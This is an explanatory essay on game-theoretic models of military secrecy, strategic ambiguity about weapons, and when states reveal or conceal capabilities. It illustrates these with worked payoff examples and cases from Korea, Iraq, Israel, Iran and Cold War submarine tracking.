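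China's secret entry into the Korean War in 1950 puzzled Schelling. Had the Chinese shown their army, American aircraft might have destroyed much of it before it could fight. At one point China told the Americans that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel as long as American troops did not, a modest demand for a government determined to prevent unification. Meanwhile it moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. The troops hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command still estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 UN troops, and General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas.

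The case fits the model, but it does not prove that China faced the trade-off. Slantchev allows that by the time Mao Zedong decided to intervene, perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred the United States. If so, China gave up no chance of deterrence by hiding its strength, and the military advantage alone would explain the secrecy.

The model does offer an answer to an older puzzle, which is why a government can stay confident when its enemy is confident too. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) reports that when Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. A rational government should worry when its enemy is eager to fight, because the enemy may know something it doesn't. But a government that has deliberately hidden its strength expects its enemy to be confident, and learns nothing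 from the enemy's eagerness. Slantchev points out that this makes a peaceful settlement harder, since the enemy's shows of strength no longer impress the government that deceived it.

Not every state can hide its resolve. Slantchev argues that open debate, which reveals a democracy's resolve, may be a handicap, although political scientists often treat it as an advantage because it makes democratic threats more believable. An irresolute democratic leader gets worse terms because he cannot benefit from the suspicion that he might be resolute, while a resolute one has to run a higher risk of war to get the same terms as a dictator.

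### Uncertainty that states create

Fearon and Slantchev assume that states already have secrets, while *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) starts with two states that have none. Each state decides how much to invest in its military, and then they bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight a war whose outcome depends on what each has built. Across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

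A state might not want to be predictable. Suppose everyone expects it to build ten divisions, and its rival makes concessions on that basis. Without a war, nobody finds out how many divisions exist, so the state could have saved money by building five. The rival can work this out and will concede less. But if everyone expects five, the state may do better by secretly building ten and refusing a poor offer. Neither expectation can last, so the state varies what it builds, and sometimes its rival guesses wrong and there is a war.

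Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this accounts for two familiar facts: states spend heavily on military secrecy, and they often disagree about the balance of power. These facts have other explanations too. The states in Slantchev's model would also pay for secrecy, and much of Soviet secrecy looks like habit. Meirowitz and Sartori's model adds that states could fall into dangerous uncertainty even if they had started out knowing everything about each other.

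Secrecy about arming can also bring on an attack. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that if everyone can see a state's military investments, the threat of preventive war deters it from trying to gain a large advantage quickly, and peace prevails. If the state can arm undetected, it may be tempted to finish arming before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. In their model, one side's ability to hide can leave both sides worse off.

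### Secret alliances

Slantchev extends his argument to secret defensive alliances. If state B secretly promises to defend state A, the promise cannot deter state C, because C doesn't know about it. But if A announced the alliance, C might build more arms or find allies of its own. A may therefore prefer to keep the alliance secret and accept worse terms from C, so that if war comes, A has B's help against an unprepared enemy.

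Secret alliances also provide a way to test theories about hidden strength. A government's private beliefs about its chances are hard to measure, but a secret treaty is a dated document that historians can compare with what happened next. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub made this comparison in 2016. *Causes of War*, in Chicago Policy Review, summarises their article. It reports that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and that Bas and Schub conclude the resulting mutual optimism is a significant cause of conflict.

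This evidence warrants caution. Historians can count only the secret treaties that later came to light. A government that expects a war has more reason to seek an ally and hide the agreement, so an approaching war may cause secret alliances as well as result from them. Rivals may also have suspected some of these alliances at the time.

*War Is in the Error Term* raises a more general problem. If a government is truly uncertain whether a crisis will end in war, some crises with the same uncertainty must end peacefully. Researchers who know no more than the governments did therefore cannot use that uncertainty to tell which crises would lead to war. Secret alliances avoid part of this problem, because researchers know about treaties that the rival did not. Even so, a statistical link between secret alliances and war could show at most that wars become more frequent, not why a particular war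 began.

### Why do some wars last for years?

Critics object that these theories cannot explain long wars. If states fight because they disagree about their relative strength, a few months of battles should settle the disagreement and let them reach the settlement they missed beforehand. Fearon even suggests that a rising state may start a war to show how strong it has become. In Korea, the Chinese attack of late November 1950 left the Americans in no doubt that China would fight in strength, but the war went on until July 1953. Slantchev's theory may explain why MacArthur advanced, but it does not explain why the war lasted so long after the Chinese attack.

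One reply is that battles reveal some things sooner than others. They quickly show how good an army is. But Fearon also lists a population's willingness to endure a long war among the things governments know privately, and an enemy can learn that only by waiting. Governments also keep hiding their reserves and plans after the war begins, for the same reasons as before.

A state may also be fighting to convince someone other than its enemy. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens, who fought much larger opponents in wars they were likely to lose. A long war can earn a small nation a stronger reputation for being hard to subjugate than a short one would.

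These replies account for some long wars, but Fearon's second explanation for war covers others without hidden information. Even if inspections showed two states each other's exact strength, they could still have a reason to keep fighting, because they may not trust each other to keep an agreement. If one is growing stronger, it cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even if it does not fear a future attack, because the peace it would have to accept later may be bad enough.

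## Can doubt about a state's weapons deter an attack?

An unarmed state can still deter an attacker that is unsure whether it is armed. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, trace the phrase for this, "deterrence by doubt", to General Hamdani, a commander in Iraq's Republican Guard, who was describing Saddam Hussein's policy on weapons of mass destruction. In a simple expected-value calculation, an attacker that would gain 2 if the target could not respond effectively, and lose 8 if it could, holds back if it puts the chance of an effective response at 20 per cent or more. An unarmed state is therefore safe from this attacker unless the attacker is more than 80 per cent sure that the state is unarmed.

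The economist Joel Sobel (1992) gives a simple version of the argument in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*. Two countries are in an arms race, and an attack is certain to succeed if the attacker has more weapons but has bad consequences if it fails. Suppose a country with 60 missiles faces a rival that is equally likely to have 30 or 90, and that victory is worth 10 while a failed attack costs 20. Attacking without knowing which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the country stays at peace. If it could count the rival's missiles, it would attack whenever it found 30.

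Weak countries therefore gain from ambiguity, and strong ones dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. But if countries can prove how many weapons they have, the ambiguity will disappear, and Sobel concludes that one of them will then attack under almost all circumstances. Before learning how their arsenals compared, both countries would have preferred that neither could prove how many weapons it had.

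### A state that can choose to arm

Sobel's countries start with their weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, let the weaker side decide whether to acquire them. A big power that everyone knows to be armed faces a small power that starts out unarmed. The game runs as follows:

1. The big power's leader privately learns how much he would gain from an attack. The small power's leader privately learns whether he is "normal" or "crazy".
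2. The big power can send a message, which is cheap talk.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme.
4. If it does, it privately learns whether the programme has succeeded.
5. The small power admits inspectors or refuses them. Inspectors never make mistakes, and they publish what they find.
6. The big power attacks or does not.

A "crazy" leader in this model is rational, but he values having weapons in peacetime more than a normal leader does and is more likely, for example, to pass them to terrorists. Inspectors can verify whether he is armed, but not whether he is crazy.

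Suppose that the big power's leader gains 2 by attacking the small power if it is unarmed, and 10 less if it turns out to be armed. If he leaves an armed small power alone, he loses 20 when its leader is crazy, which has a probability of 0.1, and nothing when its leader is normal. (Baliga and Sjöström assume that the big power loses something even when a normal leader has weapons. Leaving this out keeps the arithmetic short.) The small power loses 20 if it is attacked while unarmed, and 10 if it is attacked while armed.

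| | Small power armed | Small power unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | Big power: 2 − 10 = −8. Small power: −10 | Big power: 2. Small power: −20 |
| Big power does not attack | Big power: −20 if the small power is crazy, 0 if normal. Small power: a benefit if crazy, 0 if normal | Both: 0 |

Let p be the big power's estimate of the probability that the small power is armed, and assume for now that being armed says nothing about whether its leader is crazy. Attacking is worth 2 − 10p on average. Not attacking is worth −0.1 × 20 × p, or −2p. The big power attacks only if

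2 − 10p > −2p,

which means that p is below 0.25. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, it leaves the small power alone, whether or not there are any weapons.

A leader like this is an opportunist, who attacks only unarmed targets. With these numbers, anyone who would gain between 0 and 8 from an attack is an opportunist. A dove would lose by attacking even an unarmed target. A hawk would gain more than 8 and attacks even a target he knows is armed.

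### Why would an armed state refuse inspectors?

In this model, a small power whose programme has succeeded may be afraid to show its weapons, even though opportunists otherwise leave armed states alone. Suppose an opportunist who sees the weapons concludes that their owner is crazy. Attacking is then worth −8 to him and not attacking −20, so he attacks. The small power would be worse off for proving its strength, because the proof would also change what the big power believes about its intentions.

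That belief interrupts the unraveling, but only if a crazy leader's weapons would be more dangerous to the big power than a war against them. If the payoff from leaving them alone were −5 instead of −20, an opportunist would always prefer that to the −8 from war. Disclosure would then always deter him, and armed states would disclose.

Baliga and Sjöström argue that it is reasonable to suspect a leader of being crazy if he makes an announcement that might prevent an attack. A crazy leader has the most to gain from such an announcement because he values keeping his weapons in peacetime. A North Korean vice foreign minister seems to have worried about something similar before his country's first nuclear test. He told visiting American scientists that if they went home and reported that the North already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

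### Three ways the game can go

Baliga and Sjöström show that when inspections cost almost nothing, the game has essentially three equilibria. To compare them, suppose that half of the big power's possible leaders are doves who would never attack, 10 per cent are hawks, and 40 per cent are opportunists whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A weapons programme costs the small power 2 and succeeds half the time.

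| Equilibrium | Chance the small power is armed | Chance of attack if armed | Chance of attack if unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Full ambiguity | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Mixed inspections, after a tough message | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed inspections, after a conciliatory message | 27% | 40% | 40% |

With full disclosure, the small power shows its weapons if it has any, and a refusal to admit inspectors proves that it has none. Both kinds of leader always pay for a weapons programme, so having weapons no longer suggests that a leader is crazy. Only hawks attack an armed small power, while hawks and opportunists both attack an unarmed one.

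With full ambiguity, nobody admits inspectors, and weapons help a normal leader only by halving the damage if an attack comes, which saves 10. Since a programme works half the time, its expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 times the chance of attack, so it is worth its cost of 2 only if that chance is above 40 per cent. If normal leaders never armed, half of all big powers would attack and arming would be worthwhile. If normal leaders always armed, only 30 per cent would attack and arming would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium, a normal leader arms about 56 per cent of the time and a crazy one always does, so the small power is armed with a probability of 30 per cent.

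(An opportunist with a gain of 2 is then exactly undecided at 30 per cent, not 25. Because crazy leaders always arm, an armed target is more likely than average to be crazy, and leaving it alone is more dangerous.)

Ambiguity thus cuts the chance of proliferation from 50 per cent to 30. By forgoing inspections, the big power in effect commits itself not to single out unarmed states for attack, so they have less reason to arm. Real governments presumably do not choose at random whether to arm, but outsiders face the same doubt if only each government knows what a programme would cost it, because those with cheap programmes arm and the rest do not.

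Doubt also causes mistaken attacks. Thirty per cent of big-power leaders are opportunists who would gain more than 2, and they attack without knowing whether the target is armed. Three times in ten it is, and under full disclosure they would have left it alone. Doubt protects unarmed states only from opportunists who would gain less than 2. On average a normal small power loses 8 under full ambiguity and 7.5 under full disclosure, so in this example it would be slightly better off if it could not hide. This would reverse if a weapons programme cost 1.6 instead of 2. The chance of attack under full ambiguity would then settle at 32 per cent, and a normal small power would lose 6.4 under full ambiguity and 7.1 under full disclosure.

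Ambiguity prevents proliferation only if a programme costs between 1.5 and 2.5. Below 1.5, a normal leader always arms, with or without ambiguity. Above 2.5, he need not arm even when he cannot hide whether he has weapons, because big powers would conclude that a leader with visible weapons is crazy. In that case Baliga and Sjöström accept the usual view that inspections are best.

### Asking for inspections

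Big powers also disagree about ambiguity. Doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack, so they don't need inspectors, but they would like the small power to stay unarmed. An opportunist wants to know whether the small power is armed before deciding whether to attack.

In the mixed-inspections equilibrium, therefore, some opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and everyone else sends a conciliatory one. In the example, the leaders who demand inspections are those who would gain between 0 and about 3.3 from an attack. The small power responds to the demand by starting a weapons programme, because it knows it will be attacked if it turns out to be unarmed. After a conciliatory message, it is less likely to arm and keeps its weapons status secret.

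Hawks have an incentive to sound conciliatory because they would rather attack a country that has not armed. If there are too many hawks relative to doves, conciliatory messages reassure nobody and the equilibrium breaks down. In the example, this happens when hawks make up more than 40 per cent of hawks and doves combined. Baliga and Sjöström think hawks are rare when the weapons are very powerful, because few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons.

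### How often does doubt help?

Benson and Wen are more sceptical. They note that 190 countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, while only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remained outside it. If ambiguity deterred attacks so easily, more governments should have wanted it.

A game-theoretic model of this question has two versions. The big power can see whether the small power has armed in one version but not in the other. A "motivated" small power wants nuclear weapons for their own sake, while a normal one wants them only if it expects an attack. Suppose that a quarter of small powers are motivated, and that the big power loses 60 if it attacks an armed small power, 10 if it attacks an unarmed one, and 80 if it leaves a motivated one with its weapons. If only motivated small powers arm and the big power cannot see which are armed, its average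 loss is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5 from attacking and 0.25 × 80 = 20 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. If it can see weapons and takes them as proof of motivation, it expects to lose 60 by attacking an armed small power and 80 by doing nothing, so it wants to attack. The danger of attack then leads some normal small powers to arm as well.

Doubt deters an attack here only if the harm from leaving a motivated government armed is between 60 and 90. Below 60, the big power would not attack even if it could see the weapons, and above 90, it would attack without knowing whether they exist. The small power's weapons must also be worth more than they cost if it has to fight, and worth more still in peacetime. Even then, ambiguity makes only the motivated government, the one that arms, strictly better off. If a government's weapons would not be worth their cost in a war, a believable threat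 of attack combined with inspections can keep it from arming at all.

Benson and Wen think that India may have met these conditions before its nuclear tests of 1998. Its rivals China and Pakistan had nuclear weapons or nearly had them, and India had enough fissile material to build a bomb quickly. It also wanted the status a bomb would bring, and the United States did not press it hard to clarify what it had.

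Ambiguity might also help a state extract payment. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010), a big power never makes concessions to a small power if it can predict whether the small power will arm. A small power that was sure of being paid could save the cost of arming, and the big power would not pay it to disarm if it knew the small power had not armed. Some payments are worthwhile when the big power is unsure. The 2012 article adds that inspections allow at least as much payment, because a big power that can check what it is buying is less likely to waste its money.

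The two models reach different conclusions partly because they rest on different assumptions. In Benson and Wen's model, weapons programmes always succeed, and the big power can pay as well as attack. In both models, the range in which doubt helps has an upper and a lower limit. That range is theoretical, because neither pair of authors tests its model on a set of cases.

### Attackers who fear the weapons

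The typical attacker discussed so far is an opportunist who wants to strike a weak target. Governments also attack to prevent a rival from becoming strong, and doubt about the rival's weapons can make them more likely to do so. Debs and Monteiro built their theory of preventive war on this case, in which a state that can arm in secret may be attacked on suspicion of doing so.

Baliga and Sjöström briefly mention such an attacker, a "tough dove" who would attack an armed country but not an unarmed one. Suppose that attacking costs this leader 1 whether or not the target is armed, and that leaving an armed target alone still costs 20 with a probability of 0.1. If p is the chance that the target is armed, he attacks when 2p is greater than 1, or p is above 0.5. The opportunist in the earlier example attacks if p is below 0.25. A small power that faces both of them is safe only while each puts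 p between 0.25 and 0.5, because the opportunist attacks if it looks too weak and the tough dove attacks if it looks too strong.

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study an attacker who wants to strike only if there is a bomb and must rely on imperfect spies. They point out that this attacker's preferences are the opposite of the opportunist's, and so is their result that poorer intelligence never makes the small power less likely to build a bomb and, over a wide range, makes it more likely.

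Better intelligence also makes an attacker more cautious, even after a report of a bomb. If spies are nearly always right, a small power rarely dares to build one. Suppose, for illustration, that spies are right 90 per cent of the time and the chance of a bomb is 5 per cent. A report of a bomb is then correct only about 32 per cent of the time, because most such reports are false alarms. If spies are right 70 per cent of the time and the chance of a bomb is 40 per cent, a report of a bomb is correct about 61 per cent of the time, and a report of no bomb still leaves a 22 per cent chance that there is one. An attacker with poor intelligence may therefore strike a country that has no bomb, even after its spies have correctly reported that there is none.

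An innocent country could avoid this by opening its facilities, but some leaders would find that more damaging than an air strike. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a "provocateur", a leader who wants to be attacked when he has no bomb because the attack would win him sympathy at home and abroad. The model assumes that the attacker strikes only weapons facilities and leaves the regime in place.

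### Iraq

Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Saddam Hussein seems to have been deliberately ambiguous about them in both periods. According to an American study that Baliga and Sjöström quote, he eventually told his inner circle that the weapons were gone. He rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

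*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) reports that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home uncertain about his weapons. Much of the evidence for his motives comes from interviews with captured officials, who had their own reasons for explaining the past as they did. Nor can anyone show that the doubt deterred Iran, which may not have wanted another war after fighting Iraq for eight years in the 1980s.

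The same doubt contributed to the American invasion of March 2003. Saddam readmitted United Nations inspectors in the autumn of 2002, after nearly four years, but did not cooperate fully, and their results were inconclusive. Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American leaders much more afraid that Iraq would give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. They connect the decision to invade with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which meant treating an unlikely but very dangerous event as if it were certain.

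In the worked example, this is a change in the chance that an armed target is crazy. If the tough dove raises his estimate of it from 0.1 to 0.3, his expected loss from leaving an armed target alone rises from 2 to 6, and he attacks if p is above about 17 per cent. But Iraq still needs Iran, the opportunist, to put p above 25 per cent. If Iran and the United States make the same estimate of p, no level of doubt protects Iraq from both.

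Debs and Monteiro doubt that Saddam's several audiences explain the war, because he had been addressing the same audiences for more than a decade. Although the audiences were the same, one of them would by then tolerate less suspicion, which may answer this objection.

The United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro explain this by the damage that North Korea's conventional forces could do to the United States and its allies, a deterrent that North Korea did not need to leave in doubt. A bomb would also have changed less there, because the United States already had few military options.

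Other scholars reject the idea that uncertainty produced a rational war. The political scientist David Lake thinks both governments deceived themselves, since Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and Saddam failed to assess how determined the Americans were. Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, argues that imperfect information cannot explain the conflict, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. This is a serious objection to Debs and Monteiro's account, which depends on the United States being unable to settle its doubts without going to war.

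Saddam may have taken the risk rationally. According to Jelnov and colleagues, he did not believe ground forces would reach the heart of Iraq, and he expected his regime to survive. They also suggest he may have been a provocateur. If so, he misjudged the kind of attack he would face, because the invasion targeted his regime and not just his weapons facilities.

### Israel

Israel has never declared a nuclear arsenal and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few governments have much doubt that it has nuclear weapons, although Benson and Wen describe it as a state behind a "wall of ambiguity". Debs and Monteiro call its nuclear deterrent robust. An attacker's estimate of q must therefore be almost as high as it would be after an announcement, so Israel's safety does not depend on doubt about its weapons.

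According to a newspaper report cited by Baliga and Sjöström, Israel's silence about its weapons gives it a deterrent without inviting sanctions or encouraging an arms race in the Middle East. In their model, an armed state may also stay silent, but out of fear of attack rather than sanctions. The model also leaves out the prestige that a declared arsenal can bring. A government that valued prestige enough would announce its weapons, as India did by testing them.

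Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons cannot prevent every attack, and neither could an announcement. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, when foreign governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb. The two countries fought over territory that Israel had occupied six years earlier, and Israel was less likely to use nuclear weapons there than in response to an invasion of Israel itself.

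### Iran

Iran had signed the treaty and admitted inspectors but stayed vague about its intentions. Jelnov and colleagues write that before the 2015 nuclear agreement Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made conflicting statements about weapons and inspections, and that outsiders could not tell what he really wanted. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro opposed a preventive strike. They thought it would be costly, because important facilities were near population centres or deep underground, and very unlikely to end the programme, which might even intensify afterwards.

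In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had estimated that the country held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors later returned to some sites that had not been bombed, but for the rest of 2025 the agency could not verify what had happened to the uranium. Iran continued to deny that it wanted a bomb.

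Before the strikes, inspectors could measure Iran's stockpile, and the main uncertainty was what the government meant to do with it. The strikes added uncertainty about the stockpile itself. Iran may have created some of this uncertainty deliberately, but some probably resulted from the bombing, since the Iranians may have had trouble reaching material in damaged tunnels.

Doubt can deter an attacker only if the attacker thinks the target may already have a weapon. Most of the doubt about Iran concerned how soon it could build one. Baliga and Sjöström noted in 2008 that a state may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack when it has completed only some of the steps to a weapon, but that an attack may be unlikely once it has completed them all. When a state is only partway to a weapon, uncertainty about its progress gives a tough dove a reason to strike early and gives an opportunist little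 to fear.

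## When does it pay to reveal a weapon that works only while it is secret?

An unarmed state may gain from leaving its rivals in doubt, but a state with a working secret weapon would often rather prove that it has one. The proof may ruin the weapon, as American officials feared it would with their submarine tracking in the 1960s. Most scholars have concluded that such a state has little reason to reveal anything. Green and Long (2020) qualify this in *Conceal or Reveal*, arguing that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can benefit from revealing such a capability. They argue that the choice depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond.

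### War, crisis and peacetime

Austin Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, that a government fighting a major war will use its secret weapons because it needs to win. Long worked for the US Joint Staff by then, but he spoke only for himself.

In a crisis, a government might reveal a secret weapon to prevent a war, but the benefit may not last. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and one shows that it can disable the other's missiles. The other backs down, fixes the vulnerability, and raises the dispute again two years later. Unless the first state has permanently settled the border in the meantime, it has given up its weapon for two years of peace.

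Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, because it can influence what the adversary builds, and such gains are easier to lock in. A navy that has spent ten years building ships to guard its own submarines cannot quickly turn them into a fleet for attacking convoys or recover the money. But the adversary also has more time in peacetime to develop a countermeasure, so a state has to consider what it would lose.

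### Uniqueness and responsiveness

A capability is unique if its owner has no other way to do the same job. Responsiveness is how quickly, cheaply and willingly the adversary would adopt a countermeasure. A programmer may be able to fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but redesigning a submarine takes years.

| | Adversary would respond easily | Adversary would respond slowly or badly |
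|---|---|---|
| Capability is unique | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| Owner has alternatives | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Green and Long's 2017 article describes an early 1980s programme that illustrates a clear case for secrecy. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The programme offered a large advantage in a war, but the United States did not reveal it, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if they had known about them.

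In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The Reagan administration released its recordings of Soviet air defence radio traffic, which showed that the Soviets were lying about the incident. The Americans found these voice channels useful, but they had other sources. To stop the eavesdropping, the Soviet Union would have had to change its procedures and encryption at great expense. Its Air Defence Forces were likely to resist the change, because they were powerful and set in their ways.

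The second case shows that an adversary may not respond even when it can. It is weaker evidence that revealing a capability deters anyone, because the administration wanted to embarrass the Soviet government, not to prevent an attack.

### An illustrative formula

Some arithmetic shows how the two variables interact. (The formula is only an illustration and does not come from Green and Long.) Let L be what a state would lose in a war without its secret weapon, and A the amount by which the weapon would reduce that loss. The chance of war is w0 if the state keeps the weapon secret and w1 if it reveals it. Countermeasures then remove a share r of the weapon's benefit. The expected losses are

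secrecy: w0 × (L − A)

revealing: w1 × (L − (1 − r) × A).

Suppose L is 100, A is 40, and revealing the weapon reduces the chance of war from 10 per cent to 7.

| Share of the benefit countered | Secrecy | Revealing |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.10 × 60 = 6.0 | 0.07 × 80 = 5.6 |
| r = 1 | 0.10 × 60 = 6.0 | 0.07 × 100 = 7.0 |

The state should reveal the weapon if it expects the adversary to counter half of its benefit, but not if it expects the adversary to counter all of it. The two choices are equally good when r is about 0.64.

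Now suppose other weapons could do three-quarters of the secret weapon's job. The state would then lose 70 in a war without the secret weapon and 60 with it. Its expected loss is still 0.10 × 60 = 6.0 if it keeps the weapon secret, but only 0.07 × 70 = 4.9 if it reveals the weapon, even if the adversary counters it completely.

This calculation overstates the case for revealing if the adversary already knows about the other weapons. The adversary then learns little from seeing one more, and the chance of war may barely fall. With these numbers, revealing is better only if that chance falls below about 8.6 per cent. The weapons that a state can most safely show may therefore be the ones that deter least. If showing a weapon does not reduce the chance of war, secrecy is better whenever the adversary can counter any part of the weapon. The choice therefore depends heavily on w0 and w1, which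 no government can measure.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these submarines had short-range missiles, so they had to come fairly close to the American coast. Polmar and Moore (2005) write that the arrival of the class NATO called Yankee profoundly affected the US Navy.

American officials believed that following these submarines would give them very good warning of a Soviet decision to start a major war, and they had few other sources of such warning. They also believed that Soviet submarine technology was close enough to their own that the Soviets could easily correct the weakness if they understood it. The capability was unique and the Soviets were likely to respond if they learned of it, and the United States guarded the secret closely.

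The secrecy was not complete, however. Time's *Russia*, a Cold War report for general readers, describes American crews who pounced on Soviet submarines in "informal exercises" to teach them a healthy respect for American skills. It adds that a computer on shore could recognise most Soviet submarines from their sounds. A Soviet captain chased by the Americans knew that they had found him that day, but not how often they had followed him unnoticed.

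The Soviets learned much more from the spy ring that John Walker ran inside the US Navy. The American public heard nothing, and the US government took a while to work out what had happened. The Soviets responded by building missiles with much longer ranges and keeping the submarines that carried them in "bastions", waters near home that Soviet ships and aircraft could protect. Long describes the change as hugely expensive and slow. Even so, the United States lost much of its ability to track Soviet submarines without any chance to use it for political gain.

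Holmes gives another reason for the bastions in his review of the article. Longer-range missiles let the Soviets threaten the United States from home waters, which suited their longstanding preference for defence. He thinks improvements in Western submarine hunting pushed them in the same direction, but the spies were probably not the only cause.

Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) worked out from open sources that in a war the Soviet navy would now stay close to home to protect its missile submarines. The United States was slow to accept this change in Soviet plans. According to CNA, one admiral asked the analysts what they were smoking. The U.S. Navy accepted the conclusion after secret intercepts confirmed it.

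By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track Soviet submarines, and it talked about that ability much more openly. Long says that officials had grown confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods. Successive chiefs of naval operations spoke publicly about the capability, and officials described it to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that officials wanted to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning American military and industrial strength, and convince them that it was too high to climb. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, then Chief of Naval Operations, wrote that in a conventional war American forces would try to destroy Soviet missile submarines.

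### Did the openness work?

Long thinks the disclosures of the 1980s were fairly effective. The case is good evidence of how American officials decided to make them, but weaker evidence that the disclosures influenced the Soviets.

One difficulty is that the United States had been hinting at the threat for years. Perse's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (1986) reviewed official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they consistently implied that American forces would hunt Soviet missile submarines. Arms control reports from 1980 to 1982 denied this, but Perse doubted that the Soviets found the denials plausible. In early 1982 the Director of Naval Intelligence told Congress that the new Typhoon submarines could stay in home waters instead of entering oceans where American forces could more easily find and destroy them.

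Perse studied what the United States said it would do, and a threat to hunt submarines reveals little about how well a country can find them. He also inferred Soviet beliefs from American statements. Still, the memorandum accompanying his paper argued that the Soviets had probably already taken whatever measures they thought necessary and feasible, so new American statements would not change their plans much. If that is right, the American statements came after the Soviets had made their main adjustment.

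The officials may also have overestimated how long Soviet submarines would remain noisy. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of submarine hunting, calls 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" and the following decade a period of "Acoustic Parity".

The case also does not separate the two variables, the capability's uniqueness and the adversary's ability to respond. Long attributes the 1980s policy change to the Soviets' difficulty in responding, and does not say whether tracking had also become less unique. If it had not, the United States revealed a unique capability to an adversary that had difficulty responding, and the theory makes no firm prediction for such cases.

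Holmes also criticises the article for not explaining what its findings mean for submarine hunting today, when Russia is renewing its missile submarines and China is deploying its first serious force of them. Stefanick (2025) partly answers this in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He writes that nuclear submarines have become so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, and he expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it exposes them. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and it now says much less in public about hunting Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Green and Long's theory would explain this change if the Americans had a good method that their rivals could easily defeat, but the Americans would also say little if they had no good method.

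### Secrets that leak

The United States tried to hide both CANOPY WING and its submarine tracking, and Soviet-bloc intelligence learned of both. Long says that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to account for how well a state can protect its secrets. The formula above also assumes that the weapon will stay secret. If the state expects to lose a fifth of the weapon's benefit even while hiding it, through spies or the adversary's own progress, the expected loss under secrecy is 0.10 × (100 − 32) = 6.8 instead of 6.0. The state should then reveal the weapon even if it expects the adversary to counter 90 per cent of the weapon's benefit.

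These two cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is. Scholars can study a secret capability only after somebody discloses it, so they miss the ones that stayed hidden.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described his department's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A state can do both with the same weapon by revealing what it does and hiding how it works.

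Stealth aircraft suit this approach. Their shape and materials reflect little radar energy back to the radar, so a defender detects them late or not at all. A government that learns they exist still has to discover how to detect them. By contrast, a navy that learns its submarines are easy to follow can guess that it should make them quieter.

According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), American research on stealth began openly and became secret later. The Soviets knew enough to look for the details. Green and Long (2017) write that French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was trying to collect about Western technology. The Americans could therefore plant false information where the KGB would find it. In 1986 an American air force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth. One of the main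 planners of the CIA's deception campaign later said that the Pentagon had planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

Green and Long think the planted material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth was real, but too little to help them defeat it. In 1988 the CIA concluded that Soviet knowledge of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate future threats and possibly direct its research towards countering them, but the agency had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure.

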